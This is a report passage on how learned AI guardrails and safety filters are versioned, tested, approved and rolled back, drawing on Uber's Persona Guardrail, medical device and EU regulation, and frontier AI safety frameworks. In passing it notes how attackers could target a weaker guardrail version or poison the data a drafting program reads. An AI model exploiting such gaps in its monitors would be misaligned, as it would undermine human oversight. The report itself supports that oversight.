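Suppose that in March a guardrail blocks a nurse's question about a drug overdose. By the time the hospital complains in June, the operators have replaced the guardrail four times. To find out why the March version blocked the question, they have to reconstruct it, which requires more than the network's weights.

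| Record | What it lets the operators find out |
|---|---|
| Policy text | Whether the people responsible wanted to forbid such questions in March |
| Training data, with the source of each label | Which examples may have led the filter to block the question |
| Model and supporting software | What score the question received, if they run it again |
| Threshold and other settings | Whether that score was high enough to block it |
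| Test results and test set | Whether anyone knew about this kind of mistake before release |
| Approver, date and reason | Who accepted the mistake, or failed to look for it |

If the question scored 0.62 and the threshold was 0.65, the system should have let it through, so the software applied the fitted constraint incorrectly. If the threshold was 0.6, the software worked correctly. The operators then compare the decision with the March policy text. If the policy permitted such questions, the classifier was wrong, and if it forbade them, the hospital's complaint is about the policy.

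Some of the systems in earlier sections need further records. LiSA adds different policies to the guardrail's prompt for each case, so its operators have to log which ones it retrieved. A VEPA rule can become active or inactive as evidence arrives, without any edit to its text. If a robot updates its threshold by a formula, it effectively has a new version at every step, so its engineers need a record of the threshold at the time of the incident.

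*Persona Guardrail* describes an Uber system that checks customers' requests to AI agents and the agents' replies. For every decision, the system logs the policy version, the agent's identity, whether it checked a request or a reply, and the final outcome. One classifier serves many agents, each with its own policy. Replacing that classifier could change decisions under every policy without changing the policy versions, so a full record also needs the classifier's version.

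Privacy protections limit what operators can reconstruct. Uber's routine metrics leave out the text of requests and replies. The company keeps only a sample of the text for debugging, removes or masks personal details, and deletes it after a fixed period. In a case like the nurse's, the operators might therefore know which version made the decision but no longer have the question. They could ask the hospital for it if the hospital had kept a copy.

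### From a frozen snapshot to full service

A *Persona Guardrail* policy consists of four readable lists, which describe the permitted and forbidden intents for requests and for replies. A new feature, a new attack, a change in traffic or a confirmed error can prompt a revision. The revision then goes through these steps:

1. **Snapshot.** When staff first apply a policy, the system copies its four lists into a frozen snapshot. Later edits to the original lists don't affect the snapshot.
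2. **Clone.** Staff never edit a policy that is in use. They copy it and change the copy, which becomes the candidate.
3. **Offline tests.** The candidate has to meet preset thresholds for security, usefulness, reliability and speed.
4. **Human review.** A reviewer independent of the proposal has to approve every activation.
5. **Shadow operation.** The candidate scores a sample of live traffic alongside the active version, but its verdicts have no effect.
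6. **Limited rollout.** The candidate makes real decisions for part of the traffic.
7. **Activation.** The candidate becomes the active version, and the old snapshot stays available.

The same snapshot goes through every stage from testing to activation, so the version that reaches customers is the one the reviewer approved. If a candidate fails at any stage, the active policy stays unchanged. Uber distributes policies as configuration files, so staff can replace one agent's policy without changing the software that runs the classifier.

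The candidate has to pass offline tests on three sets of cases: one of clear-cut behaviour that every version must handle correctly, one of attacks and difficult borderline cases, and one from live traffic. Uber keeps the examples that prompted a revision out of the tests, along with near-duplicates and variants from the same attack campaign.

Live traffic has no labels, so a stronger language model judges each sampled case without access to the guardrail's decision. Independent adjudicators then settle the cases where the two models disagree. They also check a sample of the cases where the models agree, because both can make the same mistake.

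An experiment in the paper illustrates why a candidate needs to meet more than one threshold. On a benchmark of about 2,000 largely synthetic messages, a policy that listed only permitted intents missed 4.7% of the messages it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 3.6% of the legitimate ones. Adding a list of forbidden intents cut the miss rate to 2.0% but raised the false alarm rate to 8.2%. This change would have passed a release rule based only on the miss rate, but failed one that also limited false alarms to 5%.

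Shadow operation tests the candidate on current traffic without risk to customers, but it can't show how people would respond to the candidate's decisions. A customer whose request the candidate would have blocked never learns of it and doesn't rephrase. Attackers can't probe the candidate either, because they see only the active version's decisions. For a robot, the comparison is no longer valid after the first action on which the versions differ.

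A limited rollout fills part of this gap and limits the damage from a faulty version. Suppose a service handles a million messages a day, 1% of them harmful, and a faulty candidate misses 20% of the harmful ones where the old version missed 10%. The candidate would let through 1,000 more harmful messages a day in full service, but only 50 more if it handled a random 5% of the traffic. A limited rollout protects less against an attacker who finds the weaker version and sends everything to it, which is a reason not to let customers choose their version.

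Uber reports that in production the guardrail blocks less than 1% of legitimate interactions and allows less than 2% of those it should stop. The figures cover the guardrail as a whole, so they don't show how much the release procedure contributed.

### Withdrawing a version

If a regression appears during the rollout, Uber halts the rollout and keeps or restores the previous snapshot. Rolling back is quick when a version is a set of short lists, but it takes more preparation when the new version came with new weights and a new threshold, because operators have to restore the old classifier and its threshold together.

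Restoring the old version also brings back the weakness that prompted the revision. If Sangfor had withdrawn the version trained on gambling requests, its guardrail would have gone back to missing most of them. Operators then have to choose between two faulty versions, or restore the old one with a temporary measure, such as sending every gambling request to a human.

Withdrawing a version from a moving machine has to meet the changeover condition, like any other revision. Suppose engineers install a version that assumes braking of 8 m/s², discover that the tyres allow only 5 m/s², and restore the old constraint. A car travelling at 10 m/s, 8 metres from a wall, complied with the withdrawn version, which required 6.25 metres, but violates the old one, which requires 10. Even with the brakes fully on, it will hit the wall at about 4.5 m/s. A cautious rollout would therefore begin with low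 speeds or wide margins, from which the car can still return to the old constraint.

Restoring a snapshot doesn't undo what the withdrawn version allowed. Messages have reached their recipients, and an agent may have deleted files. The withdrawn version may also still influence later revisions, for example if operators used its verdicts as labels. Operators can find and remove those labels only if the records show which version produced them.

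### How often two versions disagree

Before approving a candidate, people need to see which decisions it would change. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple statistic for successive versions of a language-model system:

D = P(g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)).

Here g is the kind of outcome a version chooses for request x, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a human or authorizing an action. Operators estimate D as the share of a fixed set of test requests on which the two versions choose different outcomes.

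Suppose operators run both versions of a guardrail on 1,000 recorded requests. The old version blocks 50 and the new one blocks 40, so the share blocked falls by one percentage point. But the versions disagree on 30 requests, or 3%, because the new version allows 20 that the old one blocked and blocks 10 that the old one allowed.

| Change | Requests | Correct under the new version | Wrong under the new version |
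|---|---|---|---|
| Old version blocks, new version allows | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Old version allows, new version blocks | 10 | 7 | 3 |

Reviewers need to read only these 30 requests to find the 25 repairs and 5 regressions. They also learn that two of the regressions let something harmful through, which the overall block rate would not show.

D alone doesn't show whether the new version is better, because it would still have been 3% if all 30 changes had been regressions. Abbas and colleagues therefore use D only to identify requests that need inspection. *Persona Guardrail* similarly treats disagreements between the shadow and active versions as cases to investigate, not as an error rate.

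The statistic also doesn't detect changes in content when the kind of outcome stays the same. If both versions answer a question about medication but the new one gives a different dose, they count as agreeing, as would two versions of a robot's filter that both brake when one brakes too gently. Abbas and colleagues recommend scoring the content separately. The statistic doesn't detect shared mistakes either, so two guardrails that both miss every request in a new kind of attack have a D of zero on that attack.

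The result also depends on the mix of test requests. Suppose two versions disagree on 10% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, D is 5.5%. In traffic where 1% of requests are harmful, it is about 1.1%. Both figures are correct, but an approver who sees only the second could easily miss the change in how harmful requests are treated, so it is better to report the two groups separately.

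Small changes can also add up. If each of ten revisions changes the outcome for 1% of requests, the tenth version may differ from the original on as many as 10%. Operators who compare only successive versions would never see more than a 1% change. Also comparing each version with the original shows the accumulated change, much as it limits bio-creep in the tests described earlier.

### Who decides in practice

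The systems in this report place the decision at different points in the revision loop.

| Who decides | Example | What that person or program controls |
|---|---|---|
| A human who confirms the trigger | Sangfor's security team | Whether a revision starts and where its boundary lies, while a scoring rule handles the usual release |
| A program | VEPA | Which rules become active, according to counts of evidence |
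| Product and security staff | Uber | Each policy activation |
| A safety officer and senior managers | Frontier AI companies | The framework that sets the required safeguards |
| A regulator | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The device and, if the maker wants one, a plan for changing it |

The main argument for automatic approval is speed. Sangfor's loop can produce a revision within a day. If 500 harmful requests about gambling arrive each day and the current version misses 57% of them, a three-day wait to approve a finished repair lets about 860 more through. A release rule also applies the same criteria at any hour, even when a deadline is close.

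Human approval can be less careful than it looks. Abbas and colleagues point out that reviewers, including experts, have limited attention and tend to rely too much on automated suggestions. Someone who has to approve several revisions a week, each summarized as passing all tests, may soon approve them without reading past the summary. The list of changed decisions from the previous example gives the reviewer something concrete to judge.

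The main objection to automatic approval is that nobody is accountable for a change in what is forbidden. A program can check whether a candidate version matches the labels, but it can't decide whether the labels match what the people responsible want, and it may be unable to tell a repair from a change of policy. If a guardrail starts blocking questions about abortion because a batch of reports marked them as harmful, the affected users have no approver to ask for the reasons. The engineers can say they approved only the method, and the labellers can say they approved only individual cases.

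At Uber, a program groups errors and drafts changes to the policy, but it can't alter labels, approve its own proposal or change the policy in production. These restrictions limit the damage if an attacker manipulates the data the program reads.

An operator could treat stricter and laxer revisions differently. A revision that only blocks more could take effect at once but lapse after, say, 48 hours unless a human confirms it. A revision that allows anything new would wait for approval. Releasing the stricter kind immediately can't raise the miss rate, but someone could still use false reports to block other people's legitimate work for two days. Many retrained classifiers also become stricter on some requests and laxer on others, so the whole revision would have to wait.

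Abbas and colleagues also argue that operators shouldn't set the limits that an automatic rule applies on their own. Operators have an interest in loose limits, which make more systems look acceptable. Abbas and colleagues argue that regulators, independent overseers or the people exposed to the risk should take part. At a minimum, they recommend publishing the limits with the reasons for them.

### A regulator that approves changes in advance

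US regulation of medical devices offers a middle course, in which the regulator approves a set of future changes and the procedure for making them, so the maker doesn't need permission each time. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) sets out how this works for devices with AI software. Such a device may well contain a learned safety specification, as in a patient monitor trained to raise an alarm when someone is in danger.

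The *predetermined change control plan* has three parts, which Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, summarise as follows:

- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes the maker intends, how often they may occur, whether software makes them automatically, and whether they apply to all devices or only to some sites or patients.
- **Modification protocol:** how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and install the update, including the criteria for acceptance and for going back to the earlier version.
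- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, and the measures that reduce the risks.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. A later change needs no new submission if the plan lists it and the maker follows the protocol exactly in making it. Otherwise, the maker has to assess the change under the ordinary rules, and most such changes need a new submission. Changing the plan itself usually requires one too. The guidance isn't binding, but it is based on a statute, and a maker that departs from its authorized plan can be selling the device illegally.

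Brown and Szewczyk give examples from the guidance. The maker of a patient monitor may retrain its model under the plan to reduce false alarms, but may not add a claim that the monitor predicts a future emergency. The maker of software that examines skin lesions may extend it to other smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum standard. The plan does not cover adding heat imaging or offering the product directly to patients.

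The permitted changes improve how well the device does its existing job, while the others alter what it is meant to do. By the same distinction, a guardrail update that catches more of the gambling advice a policy already forbids would be permitted, but one that newly forbids gambling advice would not.

An earlier edition, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), gives more detail on testing and recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. This prevents some forms of bio-creep but not all. Suppose the original catches 95% of emergencies, a later version catches 98%, and each comparison allows a loss of up to 2 points. The next three versions could catch 96%, 94% and 93%. None is more than 2 points worse than its predecessor or the original, but together they lose 5 points, more than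 the 3 that had been gained. The policies in the previous section that compare each candidate with every approved version would prevent this.

Another rule limits decline when one manufacturer uses another's device as a basis for comparison. Many devices reach the US market because their makers show that the devices are substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change control plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version from before any changes under the plan. An updated version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

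Under the 2024 edition, if a change fails its acceptance criteria and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker should record the failure and leave the change out. The maker may test again if an analysis shows that the cause, such as a broken instrument, had nothing to do with the plan. This exception is reasonable, but it depends on an honest analysis.

The plan also has a version number, which appears in the FDA's authorization letter, so an inspector can check which rules applied to an update. For automatic updates, the 2024 edition suggests that makers limit how far the software may change itself. The FDA considers such plans case by case. In *Final Guidance* (2025), an FDA webinar on that edition, officials stressed that plans are optional and that makers may still submit each significant change separately.

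The approach suits changes that the maker can foresee and test. A guardrail's operator could describe in advance its response to attackers who disguise familiar requests in a new form. It could hardly do so for a kind of harm that nobody has foreseen, and the FDA asks for a limited number of specific changes. Emergency repairs, which most need to be made quickly, might therefore fall outside the plan.

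Other regulators are adopting the idea. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*, from September 2026, reports that an international forum of device regulators has issued final guidance for all kinds of software. The guidance assumes that a device keeps its original intended use throughout the planned changes. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to assess them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

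### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, a category that includes AI used in hiring, education and law enforcement. Providers have to show through a conformity assessment that such a system meets the Act's requirements before they put it on the market. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Changes to a system that continues to learn in service don't count as one if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

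Under Article 3, an unplanned change is substantial if it affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider had it assessed. A provider can therefore retrain a hiring filter every month on new applications, within limits stated at the outset, and keep the original assessment. Using the filter to decide whom to dismiss would change its purpose.

For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. The provider therefore decides both which changes to plan and whether the plan is good enough, although authorities can inspect the documentation later. Under the American system, by contrast, a medical device maker first has to convince the FDA that its plan is good enough.

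These duties don't apply yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses. The deadline is August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The requirement to tell people they are dealing with an AI took effect as scheduled in August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the expected year for the Act to take full effect.

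In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) regards the amendments as mostly cosmetic and argues that the EU has only gained time, because the demands on high-risk systems remain excessive. A provider that retrains a filter regularly can use the delay to work out which changes to describe in its first assessment, since any it leaves out may later require a new assessment.

### Vehicles and aircraft

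The same rules apply to vehicle software whether engineers wrote it by hand or trained it. UN Regulation No. 156, which the EU applies to all new cars, requires manufacturers to run a certified system for managing software updates. The certificate lasts at most three years. Before each update, the manufacturer has to determine whether it affects anything the authorities examined when they approved the vehicle type. If it does, the manufacturer needs an extension of the approval or a new one. If not, the manufacturer records its assessment and can release the update itself.

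Under the regulation, an identification number also links the software on a vehicle to the approved functions, and the manufacturer keeps a register of which software belongs to each number. If an update fails or stops halfway, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. This doesn't protect against an update that installs completely but contains a learned braking filter that is wrong. The manufacturer has to catch that error through its own tests or the approval process.

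Aviation authorities have been more cautious about systems that learn in service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that developers train beforehand and freeze at approval, but not models that keep learning in flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety also distinguishes AI that has finished learning from AI that is still learning.

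Developers can still retrain a frozen model on the ground and submit the result as a change to an approved design. EU rules divide such changes into minor ones, which have no appreciable effect on airworthiness, and major ones. A design organisation authorised by the agency can approve minor changes itself. A new version of a network that keeps an aircraft on the runway would be hard to call minor, because a small change in its weights can alter its behaviour in untested conditions.

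### Frontier AI: frameworks, constitutions and filters

Companies that build the most capable AI models make at least three kinds of decisions about what to forbid. A *safety framework* sets out which dangerous abilities the company will test for and what safeguards it requires if it finds them. A *model constitution*, which companies use in training, describes how the model itself should behave, whereas the classifier constitutions in an earlier section describe what a filter should block. The deployed filter is a trained model with a threshold, and the company can replace it without editing the safety framework or the model constitution.

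Frameworks have the most formal approval procedures, though at both Anthropic and OpenAI the final authority lay inside the company. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed safeguards and made recommendations. Company leaders then made the decision, which the board could reverse.

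California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must review it at least once a year and, if they make a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish their frameworks and later modifications. Neither law requires a state official to approve a framework before the company adopts it.

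The rules become thinner further down.

| Change | Who usually approves it | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Company leaders or the board | Publish a material change, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Model constitution | The company | No separate notice, unless the framework changes too |
| Deployed filter | The company's staff | No separate notice, unless the framework changes too |

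A developer can still breach SB 53 by deploying a retrained filter. If it promised a certain level of protection against the model helping with biological weapons in its published framework, and the new filter no longer provides it, the developer isn't following that framework. The law also requires a public report when a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, but replacing a separate classifier that runs beside the model doesn't obviously modify the model.

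The filter can matter more to users than the framework does. For example, Anthropic's August 2026 revision of the biology classifier for Fable 5 sharply reduced interventions. Anthropic consulted outside experts and announced the result, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a company to do either just because it has retrained a filter.

Sector rules may apply if such a filter is part of a medical device, a car or a hiring system. For an ordinary chatbot or coding agent, none of the rules described here requires an outsider to approve a new filter, or requires the operator to state what the new filter permits that the old one didn't. The same is true of most of the guardrails in this report, including those that a program revises every few days.
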